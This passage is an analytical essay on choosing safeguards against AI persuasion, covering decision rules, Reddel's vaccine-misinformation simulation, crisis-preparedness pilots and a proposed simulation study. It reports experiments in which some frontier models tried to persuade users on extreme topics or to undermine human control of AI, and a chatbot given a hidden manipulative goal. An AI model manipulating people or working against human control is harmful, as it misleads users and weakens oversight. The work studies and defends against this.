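In this example, the case for expected value is stronger than the worry suggests. A regulator close to the break-even point loses little by choosing the wrong safeguard, because the two have nearly the same expected result there. Suppose it estimates 40% and chooses refusals, but the evidence supported 70%. It will have left 69% of the influence in place instead of 50%. Given the grid's average unprotected shift of 2.1 points, the expected loss is about 0.4 points, which matters but is far from catastrophic.

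Expected value can also account for a special fear of large shifts. If harm grows with the square of the shift, the break-even point falls to 27%, and the regulator chooses public defence at both 40% and 50%. The regulator needs no separate rule for deep uncertainty if it can say how much worse a large shift would be.

Expected value can't settle a dispute between people who reject one another's estimates. A developer that puts the chance at 20% and a regulator that puts it at 70% could average their figures, but neither would have much reason to accept the result. They might still agree on public defence if both would find its results tolerable. This is a political argument for robustness, and it holds even if each party privately maximizes expected value.

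### Why settle for good enough?

Someone who cares about robustness doesn't have to aim only for a tolerable result. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that a regulator could choose the policy that is best in the most cases, instead of the one that is good enough in the most. The management scientist Martin Starr proposed a rule like this in the 1960s, which counts the probability distributions under which each option is best.

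Their argument for "good enough" comes from voting theory. They treat each probability distribution as a voter and each option as a candidate. Under Starr's rule, each voter names one favorite, so similar candidates can split the vote. Under a good-enough rule, each voter approves every acceptable candidate, so adding a similar one doesn't split the vote.

The worked example shows the difference if worlds replace distributions. Public defence leaves the smaller shift in 18 worlds and refusals do in 9, so public defence wins a count of favorites. Now suppose the regulator lists three versions of public defence with slightly different wording, each marginally the best in a different third of the 18 worlds. Each version is the favorite in only 6 worlds, so refusals win with 9 even though they are no better than before. Policies are easy to divide this way, so a rule that depends on how finely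 someone divides them is a poor guide.

The same argument counts against regret, the usual measure in robust decision making. Suppose someone proposes a third policy that stops 95% of the influence when displacement is 10% and none of it when displacement is 50% or 90%. The greatest regret of public defence rises from 2.6 to 3.8 points, because the new policy does so much better at low displacement. The greatest regret of refusals stays at 3.4 and that of the new policy is 4.2, so refusals now have the lowest. A proposal that nobody would adopt has reversed the choice between the two existing safeguards. It does not change the number of worlds in which each of them stays within a fixed limit, which is 19 for refusals and 18 for public defence. The new policy stays within the limit in 17.

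Lempert and colleagues prefer regret because decision-makers want to avoid choices that will look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad give this less weight than the problem of irrelevant proposals. They add that a catastrophe is bad in absolute terms. If nobody could have prevented a runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable, the regret would be zero, but the outcome would still be catastrophic. Likewise, a manipulated election is harmful even if no available safeguard would have protected it.

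Regret is still useful for comparing safeguards when both miss the limit. In the world with the highest reach, effect and displacement, public defence leaves 4.2 points and refusals leave 7.6, both above the 1-point limit. By the fixed limit, they fail equally, but regret measures the 3.4 points that the regulator could have prevented by choosing public defence over refusals. A regulator that expects to miss its target in some worlds has good reason to care about that difference.

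The voting argument is also limited. Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that approval voting may be better than counting favorites but still worse than other voting systems that need no threshold for acceptability. In the example, moving the threshold from 1 point to 1.5 reverses the order of the two safeguards. A regulator that uses a fixed threshold therefore needs a reason for choosing it, such as the typical margin of victory in the elections it wants to protect.

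We might test more directly whether robust choices turn out well by looking at their track record. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that nobody can have a track record yet for policies that play out over centuries, and that the case for choosing robust options therefore has to rest mainly on intuitions about rational choice. But safeguards against AI manipulation take effect within a few years, so regulators could record what each decision rule recommends and later compare the results, at least where they can measure how much manipulation took place.

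## Where have these methods been tried, and what came of it?

No published study appears to have used robust decision making to compare safeguards against AI persuasion. The closest is Felicitas Reddel's 2022 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *How We Change Our Minds Matters*, which tested thousands of ways for a social media platform to limit false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. Reddel ran each one under three rival rules for how people change their minds, because nobody knows which rule is closest to the truth and modelers usually pick one without discussing the choice.

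### A social network with three theories of belief

Reddel's agent-based model has 1,000 users in a network where a few users have very many followers. Each user's belief is a number from 0 to 100 that measures agreement with the statement that getting vaccinated against COVID-19 is safer for most people than not getting vaccinated. Ordinary users start anywhere on the scale. A few "disinformers" (about 7 in most runs) start between 0 and 10, post far more often than others and never change their beliefs.

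On each of 60 simulated days, users write posts in line with their beliefs, read some of the posts by people they follow, and decide which ones to trust. Each trusted post can then change the reader's belief under one of these rules:

| Rule | Effect of a trusted post | A user at 40 reads a post at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Deffuant | The belief always moves a fixed percentage of the way toward the post | Moves to about 41 |
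| Sampling | Usually none, but occasionally the belief jumps halfway to the post | Has a 2.8% chance of jumping to 65, and otherwise stays at 40 |
| Social impact | The belief always moves, by an amount that depends on the reader, the author and their relationship | Moves further if the author is popular, like-minded or close to the reader |

The Deffuant and sampling rules are the most common in the literature Reddel reviewed, and their average effects are similar. In Reddel's main world, a post under the Deffuant rule closes 1.9% of the gap between the reader's belief and the one the post expresses. Under the sampling rule, a post has a 2.8% chance of closing half the gap, so it closes 1.4% on average. After 100 trusted posts expressing a belief of 90, a user who started at 40 would reach about 83 under the Deffuant rule. Under the sampling rule, users who started at 40 would average about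 78, although roughly 6% of them would not have moved at all.

Reddel added the social impact rule because the other two leave out well-established findings from social psychology. The rule draws on Bibb Latané's 1981 theory, in which influence depends on how persuasive the source is, how close it is to the person, and how many other sources compete with it. Someone who follows 1,000 accounts therefore moves less in response to each account than someone who follows five. Users near either end of the scale are also more certain of their beliefs, so they move less than users in the middle.

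The platform in the model can train users in media literacy, delete posts that are probably false, show such posts to fewer people, or give the users who posted them "strikes" that block them for a day, a week or the rest of the run. Reddel turned these interventions into five levers. Two set the share of users who receive training and how much visibility a suspect post loses. The other three set how sure the platform must be that a post is false before it deletes the post, reduces its visibility or issues a strike. With eleven settings each for training and visibility loss, and six for each of the other levers, there are 11 × 11 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 26,136 possible policies. The platform catches only 41% of false posts, a figure taken from research on Twitter.

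Five metrics represent the interests of different groups: how many users end up above a chosen level of belief, how polarized the users are, how many posts they see, what share of posts the platform suppresses, and how much time users spend checking posts. Reddel ran every policy 30 times under each rule, for a total of about 2.35 million runs, all in one reference world. This follows MORDM, except that Reddel tried every policy on a grid instead of using an evolutionary search.

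Reddel then selected the Pareto-optimal policies, which numbered 24 under the Deffuant rule, 22 under the sampling rule and 5 under the social impact rule. These counts depend partly on how finely Reddel divided the metrics, because the selection counts policies with nearly identical results as a single policy. Finally, Reddel ran each selected policy in 50 other worlds under the same rule as before, again with 30 repeats.

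### Which results depended on the rule

| Metric | In the reference world | In the 50 other worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Users above the chosen level of belief | Mostly fewest under social impact | Still somewhat fewer under social impact; the other two rules largely overlap |
| Polarization | Highest under social impact | Still highest under social impact |
| Posts seen | Fewest under Deffuant | Still fewest under Deffuant, but with a much wider spread |
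| Share of posts suppressed | Little difference | Little difference |
| Time spent checking posts | Least under Deffuant | Large overlap between the rules |

Reddel explains the first two rows by "sticky poles". Under the social impact rule, a user close to 0 or 100 needs many posts to move away, so people who start with extreme views tend to keep them. The population stays divided, and fewer people come to accept the true statement.

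Reddel also attributes the true statement's worse performance to the disinformers, who add to the number of users starting at the lower end of the scale. But there are only about 7 disinformers among 1,000 users, so they can't explain much of the difference. About 200 ordinary users also start below 20, and the rule makes them hard to move. That alone would keep many users from accepting the statement, even if equal numbers started at each end of the scale.

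The selected policies differed less than their results. Under every rule, they trained all users in media literacy and reduced the visibility of suspect posts by at most 10%, while the other three levers varied widely. Reddel lists a clear distinction between the rules' policies as a main finding, but also calls the policies fairly similar in the thesis's conclusion. For a platform, the choice of rule therefore mainly changed how much benefit to expect. The two most common rules gave more optimistic results, so studies that use only one of them may overstate the benefits.

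It is harder to say how much of this comes from the form of the rules, because each rule also has its own parameter values, and Reddel did not fit them to the same data on how far a real post moves people. Reddel argues that the form must explain all of it, since the three versions of the model are otherwise identical. But if posts under the social impact rule have a smaller average effect, lowering the 1.9% in the Deffuant rule might produce some of the same pessimism. Setting all three rules to give the same average change after one post would separate the effect of the form from that of the parameter values.

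### The puzzle of universal training

Reddel attributes the success of media literacy training to its large benefits and small drawbacks in the model. An untrained user trusts every post, while a trained user judges 80% of posts correctly and so falls for only one false post in five. Training suppresses nobody's posts, and the model leaves out the cost of providing it. The only drawback in the model is that trained users spend an average of 30 seconds on each post, compared with 3 seconds for untrained users. In the reference world, 28.5% of users have high media literacy from the start, so training everyone else raises the average time per post from about 11 seconds to 30.

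This explanation doesn't fully work, because time is one of the five metrics. A policy that beats all the others on even one metric is Pareto-optimal by definition. Training nearly triples the time spent on each post, so the policy that takes the least time should be one that trains few people or nobody. At least one such policy should have survived under each rule, but all the policies that survived train everyone.

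Reddel found another odd result after selecting policies by belief alone, as most studies of misinformation do. Under each rule, 110 policies tied for the most users above the chosen level. They had the same three thresholds for acting on suspect posts, but they covered nearly all of the 121 possible combinations of training and reduced visibility, from training nobody to training everyone. If training protected people as well as the model's design implies, policies with more of it should have scored higher. Higher scores were possible, since the best was about 950 of 993 ordinary users under the Deffuant rule and substantially lower under social impact. Reddel calls the pattern puzzling and suggests future work on it.

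Both oddities could come from an error in the code or in how the policies were selected. Reddel has published the code, so somebody could check. Until someone does, the thesis is weak evidence for media literacy training. The comparison between the rules is somewhat more reliable, because an error that affects all three in the same way would not by itself create a difference between them.

### What the thesis left undone

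Reddel completed one pass through the method but left out its later steps. The thesis contains no robustness scores for the 50 worlds, no scenario discovery, and no further search that starts from difficult worlds.

A second search would have been useful because the reference world was less typical than intended. Reddel had sampled many worlds without any intervention and picked the one closest to the median on all the metrics. With the selected policies in place, however, users in that world saw unusually few posts compared with users in the other 50 worlds.

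Reddel didn't check how the policies selected under one rule perform under the other two. This might be both the most useful missing test and the easiest. It would show whether a platform could adopt any of the policies without knowing how people change their minds. Since every policy ran under every rule in the reference world, a first answer needs only a comparison of existing results. Testing the policies in the 50 other worlds would take new runs.

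Reddel raises further doubts when discussing the thesis's limits. Users in the model can't unfollow anyone, whereas a real user might soon tire of a disinformer who posts all day. People with media literacy skills may also use them less often than the model assumes. Reddel adds that a platform is unlikely to train all its users, especially in person, and suggests repeating the selection with a more realistic upper limit.

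The model contains no AI persuaders either, although Reddel proposes adding bots and AI-generated misinformation. Modeling AI persuaders would take more than raising the number of posts, because a disinformer in the model sends the same posts to all its followers, while a chatbot can answer one person's objections at length. The platform's levers would also be different, because deleting public posts doesn't affect private conversations.

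### Proposals for AI governance and one pilot

Max Reddel recommended the same family of methods for AI governance in a two-part series from around 2023, *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*. The second article, *Rebooting AI Governance*, outlines an agent-based model in which AI developers, regulators and the public respond to one another. Analysts would search for policies in several difficult worlds, as Bartholomew and Kwakkel did for the lake problem, and test them in tens of thousands of others. Reddel did not build the model and calls its two examples, on fairness and existential risk, very rough.

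The article usefully warns against models like DICE, which climate economists often use. DICE assumes that markets are in equilibrium and that people have perfect foresight. If AI advanced very quickly, people might panic or be taken by surprise, and a model with those assumptions would not capture these reactions. This is a good reason to avoid such a model, but it doesn't tell us how developers and regulators would behave. Anyone who builds the proposed model will have to choose among rival rules for that behavior, just as Felicitas Reddel did for beliefs.

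A commenter on the article asked how this differs from MTAIR, a project that maps experts' hypotheses about AI risk. MTAIR's longer-term plan is to combine data with experts' probabilities to calculate, for example, how likely a particular catastrophe is. In that plan, the probabilities come first, but a regulator could also ask the experts at the end of a robust decision making study for the few probabilities that would change the decision.

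More recent work also recommends planning for many futures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimizing for a single estimate. It suggests revising plans when observable triggers occur, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends robust decision making by name. Mengesha argues that developers' safety policies focus on preventing harm and include too little about how companies and governments would coordinate if prevention failed.

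Mengesha's paper mainly proposes an institution rather than a simulation. A public authority would keep a registry of possible crises, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for what they would do in each. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act, to discourage empty promises.

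A registry like this could also help model persuasion safeguards. Displacement depends on what other developers do after one of them adds a safeguard, and the filings would show what they intend. Mengesha notes that a proposal from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, would let a developer lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without similar ones. If several developers had a rule like that for manipulation, one unprotected AI model could lead the others to lower their safeguards. An exploratory model with a fixed displacement rate would leave this out.

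In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) applied the principles of robust decision making, without a simulation, to find government capabilities that would help in many different crises. One such capability is containing an AI model that is already in use. Their scenarios covered four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI. For each class, they chose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for scenarios that covered every combination of answers. This makes it harder to fill the collection with variations on one familiar threat.

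The team then rated capabilities against the scenarios. The criteria included whether a capability would be needed, whether a government could use it without preparing in advance, how effective it would be and what harm it might do to others. The team had time to rate only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they say the results are tentative. They concluded that governments would need to prepare nearly all 13 in advance.

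Mengesha and colleagues also compared five rules for choosing which capabilities to build first. Mobilizing institutions and joint international action ranked near the top under most of the rules, and they suggest that a government might therefore act before it has settled its attitude to risk. However, four of the five rules count a capability if it reaches at least the middle of a three-point scale of effectiveness, so some agreement was almost inevitable. Under the fifth, which requires the top rating, mobilizing institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified most often, in 32%.

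This pilot relies on the team's judgment where other studies use a model. It can therefore cover crises that nobody knows how to simulate, but another team that disagreed with a rating might not be able to trace the disagreement to a particular assumption. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of scenarios acts as a hidden set of weights, the same problem that counting worlds raised in the worked example. They also preferred scenarios with clear trigger events or tangible harms. Mass manipulation often has neither, so it would fit poorly in their collection.

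Other researchers use language models to explore policies. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) used generative AI to rewrite and evaluate scenarios on a large scale. *WhatIf* (2026) presents a simulation populated by language-model agents, which several people can explore and change together while it runs. Such a simulation could help a regulator notice a reaction that nobody had thought to include. But using a language model to simulate how people would respond to a safeguard doesn't remove the uncertainty about how they change their minds, because the model's assumptions about people are hard to inspect and may be wrong.

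### A transport plan in Sacramento

Planners in other fields have gone much further. *Meeting Climate, Mobility, and Equity Goals in Transportation Planning Under Wide-Ranging Scenarios* (Lempert, Syme and colleagues, 2020) applied robust decision making to parts of the 2016 regional transport plan for Sacramento, California. The researchers ran the plan through thousands of possible futures and used scenario discovery to find the conditions under which it would miss its goals.

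SSTI's *Planning for an uncertain future* (2020) gives some of the ranges used in the study. The official plan assumed that employment would grow by 49%, while the study considered growth from 21% to 61%. It also varied fuel efficiency and gasoline prices, which ran from $1 to $8 a gallon. The employment range extends 28 points below the official figure but only 12 above it, so an evenly spread sample would mostly test growth below that figure. A range built around today's best estimate of chatbot use could be just as lopsided, though it would more likely extend further above the estimate than below it.

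According to the American Planning Association's *Uncovering JAPA*, transport planners normally start from their best estimates and change one or two assumptions at a time. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) criticizes a similar practice in energy planning for missing the combined effects of several uncertainties. For example, a transport plan might meet its climate goals if only gasoline is cheap or only jobs grow rapidly, but miss them if both happen and put more cars on the road.

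Planners can also use exploratory modeling to look for the conditions that lead to success. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Sacramento Area Council of Governments Peer Review* (2019) includes an analysis of what drives a scenario in which Sacramento meets all its goals. It also covers a backcasting exercise, in which planners start from an imagined future and work out how the region could reach it. A regulator could do the same for AI influence by searching for the conditions in which even a weak safeguard is enough.

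Lempert and colleagues call their study an initial demonstration. It shows that analysts can apply the method to a real agency's plan with several competing goals. No one has done this for AI persuasion. The study can't establish that Sacramento will have better transport as a result, because we can't observe how Sacramento would have fared if it had planned in the usual way.

Gasoline prices and employment are also easy to measure, so planners can tell over time which part of the ensemble they are in. A study of persuasion would lack this advantage.

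### Do people choose better with these methods?

An experiment can compare methods directly, which a single city's experience can't. In *Testing the scenario hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. Some used a decision tool that presented scenarios, and others used one that presented forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of futures, probably because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

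This is good evidence that the way analysts present uncertainty changes what people choose. Whether those choices were better depends on whether robustness was the right goal. Someone who maximizes expected value could argue that the scenarios made participants too cautious. Likewise, a regulator who studied the scenarios where AI persuasion does the most harm might require AI systems to refuse too much.

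Past failures of government planning are a stronger argument for considering many futures. Mengesha and colleagues recount that an influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The resulting preparations did not allow for a disease that spreads through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. The planners were right to expect a pandemic, but the details they assumed mattered a great deal.

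Having many scenarios doesn't help if they are too similar. The United States based a national list of emergency capabilities on 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so the list leaned toward terrorism. According to Mengesha and colleagues, those scenarios dated from the mid-2000s and still shaped the list long after the threats had changed. Scenarios for AI persuasion could become outdated much faster. A set from 2022, when Reddel finished the thesis, might have included many automated accounts posting falsehoods but no chatbot that people ask for advice every day.

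## What would a full study of persuasion safeguards need?

The study proposed here would compare six kinds of safeguard in three kinds of situation and look for combinations that hold up under rival theories of how people change their minds.

### Six safeguards and how well they work

| Safeguard | Link in the chain of harm that it acts on |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Use: whether a manipulator can get a model to cooperate |
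| Account monitoring | Use and reach: how long a manipulator's accounts survive |
| Limits on automated messaging | Reach: how many people each account can contact |
| User verification | Reach: how many accounts one manipulator can open |
| Disclosure that a speaker is an AI | Change of belief |
| Public warnings and training | Change of belief, and perhaps behavior |

Warnings are the safeguard with the best evidence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, a short general warning cut the change in political attitudes by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%) across two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Warnings during the conversation may work better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface that points out manipulative tactics and hidden incentives as they appear. Among 488 people who asked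 for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, those with the interface moved 78% less toward that goal. However, the researchers had set the chatbot's goal themselves, while a company would have to work out the goals of other people's chatbots.

Training takes more of people's time. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 274 people either played the part of a language model in training or watched a video on the history of AI. Those who did the role-play had 42% lower odds of then being persuaded by an AI. If half of a group would otherwise be persuaded, about 37% would be after the training.

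In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still described the evidence for AI literacy as limited. These newer experiments strengthen that evidence, at least for people who pay attention. The 48% reduction in influence from warnings is close to the halving that the worked example assumed for public defence. But if only 30% of users read the warning, 86% of the influence remains.

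Telling people that they are talking to an AI does much less. The EU's AI Act has required this of chatbot providers since August 2026. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with one. The label probably made little difference because at least 98% of participants knew the chatbot was an AI anyway. A notice that also revealed its persuasive aim and instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), an experiment with 1,601 Americans, found no significant effect from labels on written messages either. Neither experiment covers accounts that pass as human on social media, where a label would tell people something new. A covert propagandist is also unlikely to disclose any aim honestly.

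The effect of refusal training varies widely between models and topics. In the test from *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), one model is told to persuade a simulated user, and another judges whether each message tries to do so. The same team's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026) repeated the test and found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts on plainly harmful topics such as terrorism. Gemini 3 Pro made them on about 90% of such topics at a low reasoning setting and about 25% at a high one.

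Even the two cautious models refused only 15% to 20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or undermine human control of AI. If models refused 20% of manipulators, rather than the 90% in the worked example, and half of those refused switched to another model, 90% of the influence would remain instead of 55%. GPT-5.2 was far stricter in Costello and colleagues' experiments, so the study should test refusal rates from about 15% to nearly 100%.

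Account monitoring depends on recognizing the manipulation that changes people's beliefs. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) examined 1,035 conversations between people and AI and found that the manipulative tactics in a conversation were not related to how far the person's belief moved. Language models predicted the movement somewhat better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but a correlation of 0.5 explains only a quarter of the variation. A platform that removes the accounts that look most manipulative could therefore miss many of the most influential ones.

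Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists user verification among its possible safeguards but gives no figure for its effect. Verification matters partly because messaging limits depend on it. A cap that lets each account contact 1,000 people a day does little if a manipulator can open 100 accounts. The study should test verification and messaging limits separately and together. The AI Security Institute tested a different kind of limit, on the length and speed of replies, which makes each conversation less persuasive.

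The effects of these safeguards may overlap, so the team can't simply multiply them. Warnings and disclosures of intent both work by alerting people to an attempt at persuasion, so the second may add little to the first. In the light-touch experiment, adding the AI's specific aim to the general warning made no detectable difference. If two safeguards each halve the influence, multiplying their effects would leave a quarter of it, when the true figure might be close to half. The team should treat the degree of overlap as one of the uncertainties.

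### Why one metric would favor over-blocking

If the study scored only the harm from manipulation, the best policy would be to stop AI from persuading anyone of anything. Suppose that, without safeguards, chatbots talk 100,000 people into false beliefs and 300,000 people out of them. The table compares three safeguards using invented numbers.

| Policy | People talked into false beliefs | People talked out of false beliefs | Net reduction in false believers |
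|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 100,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| Ban on all AI persuasion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warning that halves all persuasion | 50,000 | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| Refusals that stop 40% of harmful and 5% of beneficial persuasion | 60,000 | 285,000 | 225,000 |

The ban is the best safeguard and refusals are the worst in the first column of results. The order is reversed in the last column, where only refusals are better than doing nothing. But the last column isn't a good single metric either, because one corrected belief cancels out one new false belief, even if the false belief leads somebody to violence.

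Real safeguards have this problem too. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the training made people less likely to pay a scammer but also less likely to give to a charity. Among those who paid, trained participants gave more to the charity and less to the scammer. This suggests better judgment, but the training may simply have changed who paid. The light-touch experiment did not test beneficial persuasion.

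A simulation by Gausen, Luk and Guo (2021), in *Can We Stop Fake News?*, shows how a second metric can help choose between two policies. They fitted a model of 10,000 Twitter users to the spread of one false and one true story about COVID-19. Blocking users after three complaints reduced the average share of users spreading the false story by 33%, and warning users about misinformation in advance reduced it by 36%, a difference too small to settle the choice. But blocking also reduced the spread of the true story by 25%, compared with 12% for the warnings. With only two stories and ten runs per policy, these results are stronger evidence for measuring both effects than for choosing either policy.

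The proposed study would use six metrics and keep them separate:

| Metric | What the simulation would count |
|---|---|
| Opinion shift | Movement toward the manipulator's position, with false claims and contested opinions counted separately |
| Harmful acts | People who, for example, refuse a vaccine or send money to a fraudster |
| Concentration of harm | The share of all harm that falls on vulnerable groups |
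| Lost beneficial persuasion | Accurate corrections and good advice that no longer persuade people |
| Limits on speech | Lawful messages blocked and accounts wrongly suspended |
| Cost | Money and time spent by developers, platforms and users |

The petition experiments showed that opinion shift can't stand in for harmful acts. Average opinion shift can also hide large shifts among a few people. An average of 1 point could mean that everyone moved by 1 point, or that 2% of people moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. The second would be far worse if those 2% were, say, people in a mental health crisis.

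The fourth metric requires a rule for telling beneficial persuasion from manipulation. If the rule depends only on the method, as the definition in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* does, a chatbot that uses guilt to persuade someone to get vaccinated counts as manipulative even if the vaccination benefits them. The simulation should therefore record the method and outcome of each conversation separately, so that people who disagree about such cases can count them differently.

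### Three situations that need different models

The first situation is manipulation in a private chat. The model has to represent what users ask about, how long they stay, how far their beliefs move and how quickly the change fades. It also has to include manipulators who try another AI model when one refuses. It could leave out social networks at first, since most of the influence happens within a conversation. Most experiments on AI persuasion fit this situation.

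A model of coordinated fake accounts needs a social network, because these accounts influence people partly by making an opinion look popular. The model must include posts that spread from user to user, operators who replace suspended accounts, and a delay before the platform detects fake accounts. It must also include real users whom the platform suspends by mistake, or strict monitoring would appear to have no drawback. Reddel's model of vaccine misinformation is a possible starting point.

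The third situation is slow influence by a companion chatbot, where the model should mainly represent how small effects build up over months. Suppose a companion moves a user's opinion by 0.1 points a day. If nothing fades, the shift after 180 days is 18 points. If 5% of the accumulated shift fades each day, it levels off at about 2 points. No short experiment can reliably distinguish these two cases, so the study should include both. The model should also include the user's attachment to the companion and contact with friends who might disagree with it. People who are lonely or unwell may stay longest, which would concentrate the harm among them.

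How useful a safeguard is depends on the situation. A label that identifies an AI is nearly useless in a chat with an obvious chatbot but could expose a fake account. Verification makes it harder to run hundreds of accounts but does nothing about an AI companion whose developer has given it a hidden goal. If the team used one model for every situation, it would probably find safeguards that suit whichever situation the model describes best.

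### Six million runs

For each situation, the team might simulate 1,000 worlds, 50 policies and 4 model structures, and repeat each combination 30 times:

1,000 × 50 × 4 × 30 = 6,000,000 runs

Torres Lahoz and colleagues cite a rule of thumb by which 1,000 worlds are enough for up to 17 uncertainties. The 50 policies would be a selection, since six safeguards that can each be on or off already make 64 combinations. The 4 structures would be rival rules for how people change their beliefs. The repeats help catch rare events. If a false belief spreads widely in 10% of runs, the chance of missing it is 59% with 5 repeats and 4% with 30.

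This is manageable if the simulated people follow simple rules. *AMBER* (Pham, 2026) reports how long several software packages took on a laptop to simulate an epidemic among 1,000 agents over 50 steps. A model in which beliefs spread by contact would take a similar amount of computation. Many researchers instead use language models to decide what each agent does, and *CityReal* (2026) compares the cost of several such systems. The table applies these figures to 6 million runs, with 60 simulated days for each run that uses language models.

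| Type of agent | System | One run with 1,000 agents | 6 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | Agents.jl | 0.036 seconds | 2.5 days on one laptop |
| Simple rules | AMBER | 0.119 seconds | 8 days on one laptop |
| Simple rules | Mesa | 1.15 seconds | 80 days on one laptop |
| Language models | MobileCity | $208 | $1.2 billion |
| Language models | CityReal | $406 | $2.4 billion |
| Language models | GeAn | $1,416 | $8.5 billion |

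The rule-based runs don't depend on one another, so a team could divide them among many processors and finish even the slowest version in a few days. *ABMax* (2025) describes software that runs many models at the same time on one graphics processor.

The language-model version would remain impractical with a smaller population. *Human Values Matter* (2026) reports 312 runs, averaging 16 agents over 46 steps, that cost about $3,737 at the prices of GPT-4o, an older model. At that rate of $12 a run, 6 million runs would cost $72 million. At the prices that *E2SIM* (2026) gives for GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer and much cheaper model, the same amount of text would cost about $1 a run, or $6 million for the study, but the simulated society would still have only about 16 members. *PhysicsAgentABM* (2026) cut costs by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4 by having a language model reason about groups of similar agents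 instead of each agent separately. Even the larger saving would only reduce CityReal's cost from $2.4 billion to about $700 million.

Rule-based models can also be slow when they include large populations or long conversations. According to *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (2026), one run can take from seconds to hours. At a minute per run, 6 million runs would take 100 processors six weeks.

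An emulator can shorten this. It is a statistical model, such as Arzamasov and Böhm's random forest, that learns from a sample of runs to predict the results of the others almost instantly. If an emulator saved the same share of runs here as theirs did, six weeks would shrink to about ten days.

A search for the best policy may select an unusual policy only because the emulator underestimates its harm. *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* addresses the same problem in fitting models to data by running the real simulation on the emulator's most promising candidates, which exposes the ones the emulator misjudged. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) adds estimates of the emulator's uncertainty, which would show the team where to do more real runs. For persuasion, the emulator should predict both the average shift and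 how often a policy exceeds the limit, since averages can hide rare disasters.

A two-stage design is simpler and may be enough. In the first stage, the team tests all 50 policies in 200 worlds with 5 repeats, which takes 200,000 runs across the 4 structures. In the second, it tests the best 10 policies in all 1,000 worlds with 30 repeats, which takes 1.2 million runs. Together, the two stages take 77% fewer runs than the full design. But the first stage could discard a policy that is valuable only in rare, dangerous worlds, so the team should deliberately include such worlds and keep any policy that does best in one of them.

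The study could then use language-model agents in a small final step. At CityReal's cost, 300 runs would come to about $122,000. The agents' realism is doubtful, but they might find a way around a safeguard that nobody had written into the rules. The team could add that workaround to the rule-based model and run the model again.

### Who sets the ranges and the acceptable level of harm?

These are different decisions, and different people should make them. The ranges depend mostly on evidence, so independent researchers should set them and publish a reason for each limit. Anyone could ask for a wider range, but narrowing one would require evidence against the values left out.

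Developers have data that the researchers need, such as how many refused users come back with a new account, but they also have a stake in the answers. Under its framework, Google considers whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards when it judges whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. If they do, releasing the new model adds less risk. A developer that believes displacement is high can therefore justify weaker safeguards, so no developer should set the range for displacement alone.

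How much harm is acceptable is a political question, so a regulator or legislature should set the limit for each metric, because the public can hold them to account. They should set the limits before seeing the results. The ranking of refusals and public defence in the worked example depends on the limit, so someone who had seen the results could choose the limit that gives the answer they prefer.

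People affected by the safeguards should help frame the problem as well as comment on the results. They include users of companion chatbots, election officials, campaigners, doctors and groups that defend free speech. A campaigner might point out that a messaging limit hurts small volunteer groups more than rich campaigns, which could lead the study to add a metric. A chatbot user might explain why people ignore warnings, which could lead to a change in one of the model's rules. At the end, the same people would compare the Pareto-optimal policies and say which trade-offs they could accept.

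Turning such remarks into a computer model is slow, but AI may help. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) devised a procedure in which researchers give a language model the stakeholders' description of a problem in ordinary language. The language model identifies the uncertainties, possible actions and goals, suggests other perspectives, combines these into one model and writes the program. People check and correct the output at every step. The program runs in EMA Workbench, so analysts can start exploratory modeling immediately.

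They tried this with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant on two problems and got acceptable results after a few rounds of correction. One, the lake problem, is a weak test because a standard version of the program is public and the language model may have learned from it. The other, about a wind-power company's bids in an electricity market, was harder because earlier studies had programmed it in different ways. Both problems were hypothetical, and the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves. Real stakeholders' descriptions would probably be less complete and less consistent.

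The team should take particular care when combining everything into one model of persuasion. If a campaigner thinks voters weigh arguments and an election official thinks they follow their friends, a model that blends the two views may match neither. The team should keep them as separate model structures and test every policy under both. It should also check whether a language model from another company produces a different framing of the problem, since the first model's developer may have a stake in which safeguards look effective.

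## Can such a study justify a risk threshold?

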